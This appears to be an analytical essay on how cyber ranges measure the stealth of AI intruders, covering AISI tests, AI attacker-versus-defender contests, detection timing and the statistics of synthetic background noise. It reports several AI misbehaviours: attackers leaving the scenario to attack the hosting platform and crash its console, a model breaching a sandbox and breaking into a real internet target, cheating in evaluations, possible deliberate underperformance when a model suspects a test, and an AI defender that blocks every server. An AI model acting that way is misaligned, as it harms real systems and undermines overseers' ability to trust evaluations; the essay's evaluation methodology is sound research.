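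AISI reported that the ranges had no active defenders or defensive tooling, and that models were not penalized for actions that would trigger security alerts. It therefore could not say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended system. The step counts also don't measure how well an intruder avoids detection, because two models that reach the same step get the same score even if only one of them would have triggered alerts.

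AISI planned to add active monitoring, endpoint detection and real-time incident response. By December it had a range with automated endpoint protection but still had no one to respond to incidents.

### Endpoint protection, but nobody on duty

Zero Energy is the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with the US security company SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review its security design. It has separate Active Directory systems for the corporate, management and research divisions, a dedicated workstation for administrators, and signed or encrypted internal traffic. According to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the range is meant to test whether a model can find its own way into a network that has no planted route. Most ranges, including The Last Ones, have a planted route.

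The models started on an attack machine that was connected to the network, but they had no passwords for it. To succeed, they had to recover the stored, scrambled form of the main administrator's password for the research domain. GPT-6.2 Astra, with its safeguards switched off, succeeded in all 12 runs, as *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) also reports. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 runs, and an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped its twelfth, according to *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (EconoTimes, 2026). The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

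These results are much better evidence of ability than those from The Last Ones, because the models had to find weaknesses that the designers did not know about. They are only slightly better evidence of stealth. The endpoint protection evidently did not block enough to stop the models. Its alerts matter only if someone reads them, and Zorz notes that the range had no security operations centre (the team that watches for alerts in a large organisation) and no incident response by people or AI. A run could meet the goal regardless of how many alerts it raised, and Zorz does not report the number.

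The models took long enough that a security team might have made a difference. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run lasted 15.4 hours and cost $168, and GPT-6 Astra's lasted 42.6 hours and cost $429. (The five hours in Constantin's headline presumably refers to one of the faster runs.) A team on duty would have had most of a day to notice the first model and nearly two days for the second. Whether it would have noticed them depends on how many alerts they caused and how many harmless alerts appeared at the same time, but Zorz gives neither number.

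AISI listed several other caveats. It had turned off a group of Windows protections, including Credential Guard, which isolates stored login secrets, because they worked badly on virtual machines running inside other virtual machines. As in Bennouna's GHOSTS demonstration, this weakened the network's defences to accommodate the test. A misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. The network was small, entirely on the company's own premises, and had none of the old systems that most organisations accumulate.

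The absence of real users is another item on AISI's list. Scripts could still have imitated some, although Zorz mentions none.

### Decoys for the attacker

AgentCyberRange gives the intruder many more chances to make mistakes. Its eight networks contain 156 machines, of which only 43 are part of a planned attack route. The other 113 are decoys or supporting services. Some networks have honeypots, which are services that exist only to attract intruders. Some have anti-virus software or a program that quarantines suspicious files and blocks suspicious connections. In selected networks, an AI model acts as a defender and reacts to repeated failed logins or noisy scans.

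The decoys make the network look fuller to the attacker, who has to work out which machines are worth attacking. But a decoy server that nobody visits adds almost no harmless activity, so the simulated defender can treat nearly every failed login as hostile.

Honeypots depend less on background activity than any other part of this design. Ordinary staff have no reason to connect to one, so an alert from a honeypot is usually worth investigating even in a busy office. Some harmless programs do connect to them, such as software that scans the network to list its machines, but honeypots should still produce far fewer false alarms than failed logins do.

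Liu and colleagues tested six AI systems, allowing each at most 500 steps and two hours per network. GPT-5.5 did best, gaining control of an average of 31.7% of the scored machines when given only the entry points and 46.3% when also given details of the weaknesses. The other systems scored between 5.7% and 15.0% with only the entry points. The percentages are consistent with 41 scored machines, but the planned routes include 43, and the paper does not explain the difference. The results for Claude Opus 4.7 exclude 12 trials in which it refused to continue.

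When anti-virus software removed a malicious file, the AI systems could often alter the file and regain access. But they also repeatedly set off honeypots and left warning logs that could expose an attack to real defenders. Liu and colleagues concluded that stealthy, disciplined operation was still an open challenge for AI systems.

That conclusion rests on a description of the agents' behaviour. The paper doesn't report how many honeypot alerts occurred per run, or how often the simulated defender noticed or stopped an attack. It shows progress for each of the eight networks, but the networks differ in layout and difficulty as well as in their defences. Nobody ran the same network both with and without its defences, so the effect of the simulated defender is unknown.

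The instructions may also have encouraged the noise. The paper's sample prompt tells the agent to compromise as many machines as it can, to "iterate aggressively", and to use as much of its budget as possible. It doesn't include any instruction to avoid notice. The score counts only machines where the agent left a marker file to prove its control. Taking time to be careful would probably have lowered an agent's score, so the noise is weak evidence of how these agents would behave if asked to be quiet. The models are also from the first half of 2026, and GPT-6 Astra has since overtaken them.

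Everything in these networks runs in Linux containers, so synthetic users that need a Windows desktop, like WinNTGen's, could not have run in them. The researchers say they did not test phishing or attacks on Windows domains.

### A defence that would lock out the staff

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues built their test around an AI defender. They argued that a fixed range becomes too easy as models improve, whereas an AI defender improves along with the attacker. Claude Opus 4.6 was the attacker in every contest. The defender was either the same model or alias2-mini, a much smaller model that Alias Robotics designed for organisations that cannot send their data to an outside company.

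Their clearest results come from two networks on MHBench, an open-source platform for emulated networks. Each session lasted an hour, and the attacker tried to capture one flag per machine. On the network with six machines, it captured all six flags when unopposed and four when one AI defender was on the main web server. It captured none when there was a defender on every machine or a single defender controlling all of them. On the network with 30 machines, the attacker captured 20 flags unopposed, between 18 and 21 when a defender protected one machine, and none when the defenders covered the whole network. The two defending models did equally well.

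On the larger network, the defenders won by setting the firewall on every machine to drop connections by default. According to Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, this made every server unreachable.

A company would be very unlikely to accept this. The network contains ten web servers, ten employee machines and ten databases, and real employees would have found that nothing worked at about the same time as the attacker did. The test did not penalize the defender for the closure because there were no users to lock out. One defender assigned to a single web server locked itself out in the same way, which helped its score because the server no longer gave the attacker a way in.

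Synthetic users would have exposed the problem. If scripts on the ten employee machines had kept visiting the web servers, the researchers could have reported the share of successful visits alongside the number of captured flags. LARIAT's operators already used that share to check whether a range was working properly. MHBench gives the same score to a defence that blocks the attacker while 95% of visits still succeed and to one that blocks the attacker and every visit.

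Users would also change how a defender responds to suspicious activity. A defender who can cut off any machine without complaint has little reason to wait for better evidence. In an office, every mistaken block interrupts someone's work, so a sensible defender tolerates some odd behaviour, which gives an intruder more room. The MHBench defenders may therefore be tougher opponents than a real security team.

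The scores also overstate what some defenders achieved. The paper counts every flag that the attacker fails to capture as a success for the defence. On the larger network, a defender placed on a database gets a success rate of 33% because the attacker took 20 of 30 flags. But that defender made no difference. The attacker also took 20 flags when there was no defender, because it never found the way to the databases.

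### How much difference did the defenders make?

The researchers repeated the comparison on two more elaborate networks from CYBER RANGES, a company that runs exercises for armed forces and governments. The military network has about 15 machines and joins a healthcare provider to a government agency. The enterprise network belongs to a technology company and has about 20 machines. It also has 22 user accounts, but the description doesn't mention anyone using them.

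Both networks contain one kind of distraction: malware and other traces of earlier simulated break-ins. A defender can therefore find something alarming that is unrelated to the current attacker. This is more realistic than a clean network, but it adds no harmless activity. The defender got 30 minutes to clean up before the attacker started. It also had full plans of the network and the administrators' passwords, while the attacker had to discover everything.

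Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues ran two sessions on the enterprise network without a defender. In one, the attacker took control of 11 of the 13 machines it had found, in a little over four hours. In the other, it took control of 6, partly because some Windows workstations crashed. Against a Claude Opus 4.6 defender, it also took control of 6, and needed more than twelve hours. The 45% reduction they credit to the defender is the drop from 11 machines to 6, which is as large as the difference between the two undefended sessions. The extra eight hours are more convincing evidence, but they come from a single run.

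The small model made no visible difference there. The attacker again took over 11 machines, in under five hours. The defender had changed none of the domain passwords, and after about four hours it accidentally locked itself out of its own computer.

On the military network, the attacker eventually captured everything when unopposed, but captured nothing against either defender. This comparison is also uneven, because the unopposed attacker needed about 48 hours over five sessions, while the defended runs lasted 6 hours 53 minutes and 4 hours 39 minutes. In the first unopposed session, which lasted 4 hours 10 minutes, the attacker controlled only three machines, so a defender in a run of that length prevented the capture of at most three machines.

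The defender probably contributed less in the run with the small model. It put firewall rules on its own machine instead of on the firewalls it was meant to protect, and it monitored the internal network while the attack came from outside. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues attribute the result mainly to strong passwords and other protections that were in place from the start.

The Claude Opus 4.6 defender detected the attack. Its monitoring software produced 4,157 alerts within 32 minutes, about 130 a minute, and the defender had contained the attacker 16 minutes later. Analysts at the supercomputing centre that Yang and colleagues studied faced an average of between 17 and 93 alerts a minute. The two systems count different things, so the comparison is rough, but an attacker this noisy might well have stood out on a busy network too. The paper does not report how many of the alerts were false,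 a figure that would show how hard the defender's job was.

When the defence blocked them, some attackers also left the scenario and attacked the platform that hosted the range and the defender's machine, until the researchers added limits to the attackers' instructions. The platform is a simulation artifact that an intruder can exploit. In one of the later contests, the attacker crashed the range's console, and the researchers scored the contest as a draw.

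### Timing the first detection

Balassone and colleagues reused the two CYBER RANGES networks to study how well AI attackers imitate known groups. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the documented habits of five groups linked to Russia, China or North Korea. Each of the five resulting attackers faced both defending models on both networks, for a total of 20 contests. Each contest lasted about six hours, including the defender's half-hour head start.

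The attackers won all ten contests on the enterprise network but none on the military one, where nine ended in successful defences and one in a draw. The pattern was the same whichever group was imitated and whichever model defended. The researchers attribute it to the layout of the networks. The military network is divided into isolated sections, while the enterprise network is easy to move around in after the first break-in.

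The distinction between wins and losses was less clear than those totals suggest. The paper defines an attacker win as gaining control of the domain or taking three machines by moving through the network, and a defender win as holding the attacker to at most one machine. In one enterprise contest, the attacker took two firewalls and went no further, which was counted as an attacker win. In one military contest, the attacker also took two machines, after the defender's session had ended, but this was counted as a defence.

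This test comes closest to measuring stealth directly. For each contest the researchers recorded:

time to detection = time of the defender's first detection event − time of the attacker's first observable action

A detection event can be an alert, a log entry or an action by the defender in response. Detection times ranged from 8 minutes to over 2 hours, and three attackers were never detected. Network scans and failed logins exposed most of the others. The model that ran the agents also drafted a timeline of each contest from the raw logs, and a person checked it.

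Because a log entry may sit unread for hours, this definition could give a contest an early detection time even if the defender had no idea that anyone was there. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* is also unclear about what counts as detection. In its enterprise run, the small model noticed suspicious connections within 54 seconds, yet the paper puts its detection time at about 20 minutes. The paper also calls this ten times faster than the larger model's time of about two hours, but those times make it about six times faster.

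Three of the 20 attackers went undetected, so their detection times are known only to be longer than the contest, which gave the attacker about five and a half hours. Averaging only the 17 known times would make the attackers look less stealthy than they were. A median of all 20 avoids this problem because the three undetected attackers can be ranked as having the longest times.

A long detection time can also reflect a poor defender. On the military network, one attacker made more than 80,000 attempts to guess passwords, and the small model never detected it. That attack was not stealthy, and it took over no machines. On the enterprise network, another attacker took over the whole domain in 84 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.6, the defender, noticed nothing. Both attackers count as "never detected". Separating the attacker's stealth from the defender's competence requires running the same attack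 against several defenders and the same defender against several attacks. The 20 contests partly do this, but they include only one run of each combination, so chance could account for many of the differences.

One defender on the enterprise network noticed the breach within 21 minutes but still lost four machines. It also caused five incidents by tightening security too aggressively. The network had no employees on it, so there was no record of what work those incidents would have interrupted.

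Balassone and colleagues did not see the attackers use traditional concealment methods, although several of the groups they imitated are known for them. But in 8 of the 10 enterprise contests, the attackers worked through the network's own management software, which the researchers call an emergent form of stealth. How well this hides an intruder depends on how often real administrators use the same software and what they do with it, and the only administrator in these contests was the defender.

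The short contests probably encouraged haste too, because a group known for staying hidden for months cannot show much patience in an afternoon. Waiting also has no benefit if the network will be no busier the next day.

### Evasion as a separate exercise

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes a newer set of tests that includes evasion as a separate skill. One of its three suites consists of short, well-defined challenges in simulated network attacks, finding and exploiting software flaws, and evasion. GPT-6 Astra solved 20 of the 22 challenges at least once. In another suite, which tests complete attacks, its average success rate was 59%, compared with 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

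Testing evasion separately makes it easier to see whether a model has the skill, but an intruder also has to evade detection throughout a long attack, when being careful slows everything down. The total of 20 out of 22 combines all three areas, so it doesn't show how many of the two unsolved challenges were in evasion.

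## What does a stealth score show when the background is synthetic?

A stealth score might be the share of runs in which an intruder goes unnoticed, or the time until the defenders find it. The score depends on the defender and the background as well as the intruder, so the same model can score very differently on two networks.

Flaws in a synthetic background can make a stealth score too low or too high. If they make intruders easier to spot than in a real network, catching a model in the test is weak evidence that a real company would catch it, and a model that goes unnoticed is either very stealthy or facing a poor defender. If the flaws make hiding easier, a real company would probably catch any model that the test catches, but a model that goes unnoticed may not be stealthy.

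### One intruder among 1,000 sessions

Suppose a network has 1,000 harmless sessions a day and one intruder session. The intruder opens an administrative tool, and the detector flags every session that opens one. The defender has time to examine ten alerts a day and will recognise the intruder's session if it is among them.

If the synthetic users never open administrative tools, the intruder's alert is the only one, and the defender always examines it. If 2% of the harmless sessions open them, there are also 20 false alarms. A defender who picks 10 of the 21 alerts at random has a 48% chance of examining the intruder's. The intruder's chance of going undetected that day rises from zero to 52%, even though its behavior is the same.

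With *F* false alarms and time to examine *k* alerts:

chance of examining the intruder's alert = *k* / (*F* + 1), or 1 if *k* is at least *F* + 1

| Harmless sessions that open administrative tools | False alarms a day | Chance of examining the intruder's alert |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 100% |
| 0.5% | 5 | 100% |
| 1% | 10 | 91% |
| 2% | 20 | 48% |
| 5% | 50 | 20% |
| 10% | 100 | 10% |

The first nine false alarms don't change the score, because the defender still reviews every alert. A laboratory that adds a few synthetic users and sees no change in its results therefore can't conclude that background activity is unimportant. Beyond nine false alarms, the score is very sensitive to a number that the laboratory may have guessed. The 2% here is invented, and a real figure would have to be measured on the kind of network the test imitates.

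An intruder who has to open such a tool once a day for five days has a (11/21)⁵, or about 4%, chance of escaping examination every time. A good score in a one-day test is therefore weak evidence that a model could stay hidden for a month.

### Users who are too regular or too erratic

A synthetic background can have the right number of administrative sessions and still make an intruder easy to detect. If all 20 sessions come from one synthetic administrator who runs the same script at the same times every day, an anomaly detector would learn the pattern, or a person would filter it out. The intruder's alert would again be the only one left.

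Users who behave predictably also let a detector be stricter than it could be in a real office. When Mahoney and Chan mixed real traffic into the simulated 1999 traffic, their detector LERAD had to discard rules it had kept on the simulated traffic alone. On a network where nobody does anything unusual, a detector can treat all unscheduled administration as hostile without raising false alarms. This makes intruders look less stealthy than they are, especially if they work through ordinary management software, as most of the attackers on Balassone and colleagues' enterprise network did.

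Erratic synthetic users cause the opposite error. With one of the language models that Yu and colleagues tried, synthetic employees failed more than a fifth of simple tasks at the first attempt. If such failures set off alerts, the defender has to search through false alarms that would not occur in a real office. In the example, raising the share of sessions that cause false alarms from 2% to 10% cuts the defender's chance of finding the intruder from 48% to 10%, so a clumsy intruder could look stealthy.

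The same synthetic background can overstate an intruder's stealth for some techniques and understate it for others. For example, the synthetic users might log in erratically but never use administrative tools. An intruder who causes failed logins would then be harder to detect than on a real network, while one who uses administrative tools would be easier to detect. The total number of false alarms could still be about right by accident.

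Synthetic users modelled on people may also leave out the activity of legitimate AI agents, which is now common on company networks. Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026), in a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, say that AI intruders may blend in with these agents. This is a forecast, but if it is right, a test whose harmless users all behave like people will make AI intruders look less stealthy than they would be in a company that runs many agents.

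### Clues that only the test provides

An artifact that marks the attack makes an intruder look less stealthy, as the time-to-live values in the 1999 data did. Current tests could have similar problems. According to Zorz, the models in Zero Energy started on a machine running Kali Linux, a version of Linux that comes with security-testing tools and that few office workers use. A defender who flagged everything from that machine would have caught every run without examining the model's actions.

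Zero Energy had no defender, so this clue could not have affected its results, but it would matter if AISI added a defender. The clue may be fair, since a real intruder may also connect an unfamiliar machine. Its fairness depends on whether the test represents an outsider with their own equipment or someone who has taken over an employee's computer.

An artifact can also hide an attack. If a laboratory tells its defenders to ignore the traffic that controls the synthetic users, they will miss an intruder who gets into the control system. That intruder would get a good stealth score, but a real office has no such system to hide in.

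### Two real security teams

CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, ran simultaneous red-team exercises at two organisations and published the results on 25 August 2026. *Water sector passes, government sector fails* (Starks, 2026) reports that three employees at a water utility clicked on a malicious link. The utility's security staff isolated the three workstations in 2, 10 and 20 minutes.

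At a government organisation, the red team gained high-level control of the network and reached sensitive systems without anyone noticing. The security staff had received low- and medium-severity alerts about the red team's activity, but also thousands of false alarms, some rated more severe, which CISA said "obscured the alerts triggered by red team activity". The low ratings alone do not explain the failure, because the alert that the water utility acted on was also only of medium severity, according to IntelFusions' *One SOC caught CISA's red team in 2 minutes. One never did* (2026).

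The defender in the worked example picks alerts at random, but real teams usually start with the most severe. If ten of the 20 false alarms are rated more severe than the intruder's alert, the chance that the team examines the intruder's alert falls from 48% to zero. The false alarms in a synthetic background therefore need to be realistic in severity as well as number.

The example also assumes that a defender who sees the alert recognises the intruder. *CISA Red Team Fully Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs* (Paganini, 2026) reports that the government organisation's staff examined some alerts caused by the red team, but could not work out who owned the system or what it was for, and closed the case as a false alarm. If defenders recognise only half of the intruders they examine, the 48% becomes 24%. Test networks rarely include such confusion. In Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues'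 contests, for instance, the defender had full plans of the network, which would make an intruder look less stealthy than in an organisation that has lost track of its own servers.

The two exercises do not isolate the effect of false alarms. CISA used comparable techniques in both, but the government organisation also had several security teams that used different products and could not see one another's alerts. Its analysts had no written procedure for passing on a problem. Any of these conditions alone could have let the red team go unnoticed.

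The water utility had real employees too, so a busy network does not always hide an intruder. CISA advises establishing what normal activity looks like and filtering out routine alerts. Defenders in a test need time to do the same. If a laboratory switches on a noisy background an hour before the attack, the intruder will probably look stealthier than it would against a team that knows its network.

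The quick detection was only a partial success. After the utility isolated the workstations, its staff gave the red team access to another machine so the exercise could continue. The red team then took over the whole domain, and the defenders did not notice it again until it reached a machine that controlled access to the industrial equipment. A single score would combine the two-minute detection with the loss of the domain, so reporting detection separately for each stage of the attack would be more useful.

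### Security software that changes during the test

A stealth score can also change because the defence changes. In *Closing the Sim-to-Real Gap*, Prinos and Brush (2026) tested Microsoft Defender XDR, a commercial product that detects attacks on a company's computers and can block them automatically. They ran an automated attack tool against eight laboratory machines to compare AI agents that adjust the product's settings. Both researchers work for Horizon3.ai, which sells the attack tool.

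On 18 May 2026, before any agent had changed a setting, Defender's automatic response system blocked 111 actions. On 20 May, with the same laboratory and settings, it blocked 991 and used types of block that had not appeared in the earlier records. Researchers who tested one model on 18 May and another on 20 May could easily have mistaken this change for a difference between the models.

Alerts left over from earlier runs caused some of the trouble. They had built up until the product rated the machines as high-risk, and it then cut off accounts and machines so early that several attacks in a row produced almost no data. This makes the next intruder look less stealthy and less capable than it is. Prinos and Brush began clearing old alerts and resetting the risk ratings between runs, but only after the runs on 18 and 20 May, so leftovers may explain part of the jump. They can't explain everything,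 because in a later trial the number of blocks rose from 71 to 924 despite the clean-up, and the agent in that trial had not switched on any protection.

The product also blocked essentially only the account from which the attack tool began to spread. Other accounts that the tool used, including administrator accounts, continued to work. Prinos and Brush think their results might have differed if the attack had started from another account.

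Alert times are a weak basis for measuring how long an intruder goes unnoticed. For some rules, Defender reports each process at most once an hour. For the two rules that the agents used most, the typical delay between an attack action and the matching record was 8 to 24 minutes. The fastest detection in Balassone and colleagues' contests took 8 minutes, so a similar delay there would have greatly changed the result. Their networks used different monitoring software, which may not have this problem.

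The laboratory had no users, but a rule for detecting password theft still fired 55 times, mostly on Windows' own background processes rather than on the attack tool. A network without users can therefore produce some false alarms, but not the ones caused by people doing their jobs.

The lack of users affected the defence as well. Prinos and Brush left out protections for web browsing because nobody was browsing. They also treated a setting that warns the user as a complete block, because nobody was there to click past the warning. The first choice makes the defence weaker than a real company's, and the second makes it stronger. They say their results depend partly on the presence of users, but they did not test how much.

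These results show that a laboratory can't assume a commercial product will stay the same just because nobody changed its settings. They come from one product, one small network and one attack tool, so how often other products change is still unknown.

### An intruder that knows it is in a test

The errors described so far would occur even if the intruder believed the network was real, but an AI model may doubt that it is. AISI's *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?* describes an April 2026 experiment with OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent. AISI put the agent in a sealed-off test environment and told it to find out as much as it could about where it was and why it was there.

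The agent identified AISI from names in the network settings and security certificates, and worked out an employee's full name from a username. It reconstructed the history of AISI's research from a list of more than a thousand AI models. AISI tried to hide these clues after each round, but the agent kept finding other ways to recover the information. It also concluded that it was being evaluated.

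AISI had asked the agent to investigate, so the experiment does not show that a model would do so unprompted during an attack. The environment also did not imitate an office, so it is only a plausible inference that a model would recognise scripted colleagues. A program that reports to a GHOSTS server, or an office where everybody's emails have the same layout, would be easier to interpret than some of the clues OpenClaw used. Leaving the users out would not solve the problem, because AISI warns that an empty environment can itself be a sign of a test.

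A model that suspects it is being tested could appear either more or less stealthy than it would be elsewhere. It might deliberately do badly, or make more noise than usual because it thinks no real company can be harmed, and either would make it look less stealthy. It might also be unusually careful because it expects the testers to count alerts, which would make it look stealthier. More runs would not average out this error if the model reaches the same conclusion every time.

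Some real incidents suggest that a model's beliefs about its surroundings can change what it does. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic's Claude Breaches Sandbox During Model Security Evaluations* (2026), Anthropic reviewed 141,006 past evaluation runs and found three incidents across six runs. Chaos Labs' *Capture the Flag* describes two of them. In one, Claude Mythos 5 saw signs that it might be on the live internet but decided that it was in a simulation after all. In the other, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets on the public internet and broke into one. It later concluded that the target was real and stopped.

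Scanning 9,000 targets is not stealthy. The model may have been so noisy because it treated nothing as real, but there was no comparison run in which it was told the truth from the start.

### Checks

A laboratory could look for most of these errors before publishing a score. Some of the checks in the table come from earlier studies. Others are inferred, and nobody seems to have tried them in a test of an AI intruder.

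| Check | What it would catch | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Runs without an attack | Too few or too many false alarms; defenders who always report an intrusion | Source for counting false alarms: Microsoft's advice to observe them for 30 days before blocking anything, which Prinos and Brush cite. Use in tests of AI intruders: inference |
| A detector that reads one attribute | An artifact that marks the attack | Source: Mahoney and Chan's one-byte detector |
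| Attack and harmless activity from the same kinds of machine | Clues from the attacker's equipment or its place in the network | Inference from Mahoney and Chan's explanation of the time-to-live values |
| Several user models | Scores that depend on how regular or erratic the users are | Inference from Bartlett and Mirkovic's tests of network tools |
| Different starting accounts | Defences that react to one account and ignore the rest | Source: Prinos and Brush |
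| The same scripted attack at the start, middle and end | Security software that changes during the test | Inference from the change that Prinos and Brush observed |
| Detection at a stated false-alarm rate | High detection rates that come from flagging everything | Source: the DARPA evaluations. Use in tests of AI intruders: inference |

Runs without an attack are probably the most useful addition. All 20 of Balassone and colleagues' contests had an attacker, so a defender that always reported an intrusion would have been right every time. Suppose an AI defender reports an intruder in nine out of ten runs with an attack, but also in eight out of ten without one. Its reports would barely distinguish the two, so the nine detections would reveal very little about the attacker's stealth. The laboratory would have to mix the two kinds of run in random order, because a defender that can predict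 an attack can treat everything as suspicious.

The one-attribute detector takes little effort to test. The laboratory would try each session attribute on its own, such as machine type, account age or hour of day. If any of them identifies the intruder with almost no false alarms, someone has to decide whether it would also do so in a real office. Finding no such attribute is less informative, because a combination of attributes may still reveal the attack, as in the earlier example of the accountants and technicians.

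Running the attack and the synthetic users on the same kinds of machine would prevent some artifacts. If the intruder is supposed to have taken over an employee's computer, the attack should start from a computer that a synthetic user also works on, with the same software and login history.

A complete result for the worked example would be that the defender found the intruder on 48% of days, with 20 false alarms per 1,000 harmless sessions and time to examine ten alerts. Another laboratory could compare its own results with that and work out how often the defender would find the intruder with more time. Mittelsteadt and colleagues recommend using AI to sort through alerts. A system that could examine all 21 alerts would always reach the intruder, although it would still have to recognise the intruder.

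The number of runs also limits what a score can show. If defenders catch a model in 10 of 20 runs, the margin of error is about 22 percentage points either way. With 100 runs, it is about 10 points. At GPT-6 Astra's median cost in Zero Energy, 100 runs would cost roughly $43,000, and testing five user models separately would cost five times as much. It would be cheaper to record the alerts from one set of attacks and combine them with the false alarms from each background, much as Mahoney and Chan mixed traffic. This too is an inference, and the method would not work for an intruder that reacts to what the users do.

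None of these checks would reveal whether the model thinks it is in a test. To find that out, someone has to read what the model wrote during the run. Reading it can also reveal cheating, which AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

### What an undefended network still measures

A laboratory that only wants to know whether a model can break in needs very little realistic background activity. Zero Energy clearly separated the two newer models from GPT-5.6 Sol, and a more realistic background would not have made that difference clearer. Zorz quotes AISI's description of how the successful models formed hypotheses, designed experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges. These findings are about ability and don't depend on whether anybody would have noticed the intrusion.

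Comparisons between models also work without defenders, as long as every model faces the same network. AISI used the range The Last Ones to study how far open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, lag behind the leading models. Mittelsteadt and colleagues treat success on the same range as a warning of what is to come, even though it is weakly defended.

A model's performance on an undefended network is also a rough upper limit on its performance on a defended one, because a model that cannot reach its goal unopposed is unlikely to reach it against defenders. The limit is not strict, because real users also create openings for attackers. CISA's red team, for example, got into both organisations through phishing.

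The argument for undefended ranges is weakest when someone uses the ranking to judge which model would be more dangerous to a company with a security team. Suppose model X reaches its goal in all ten of its runs, but a competent team would have stopped nine of them. Model Y reaches its goal in only four of its ten runs, and the team would have stopped one of those four. X ranks higher without defenders, even though Y would succeed three times against the team and X only once.
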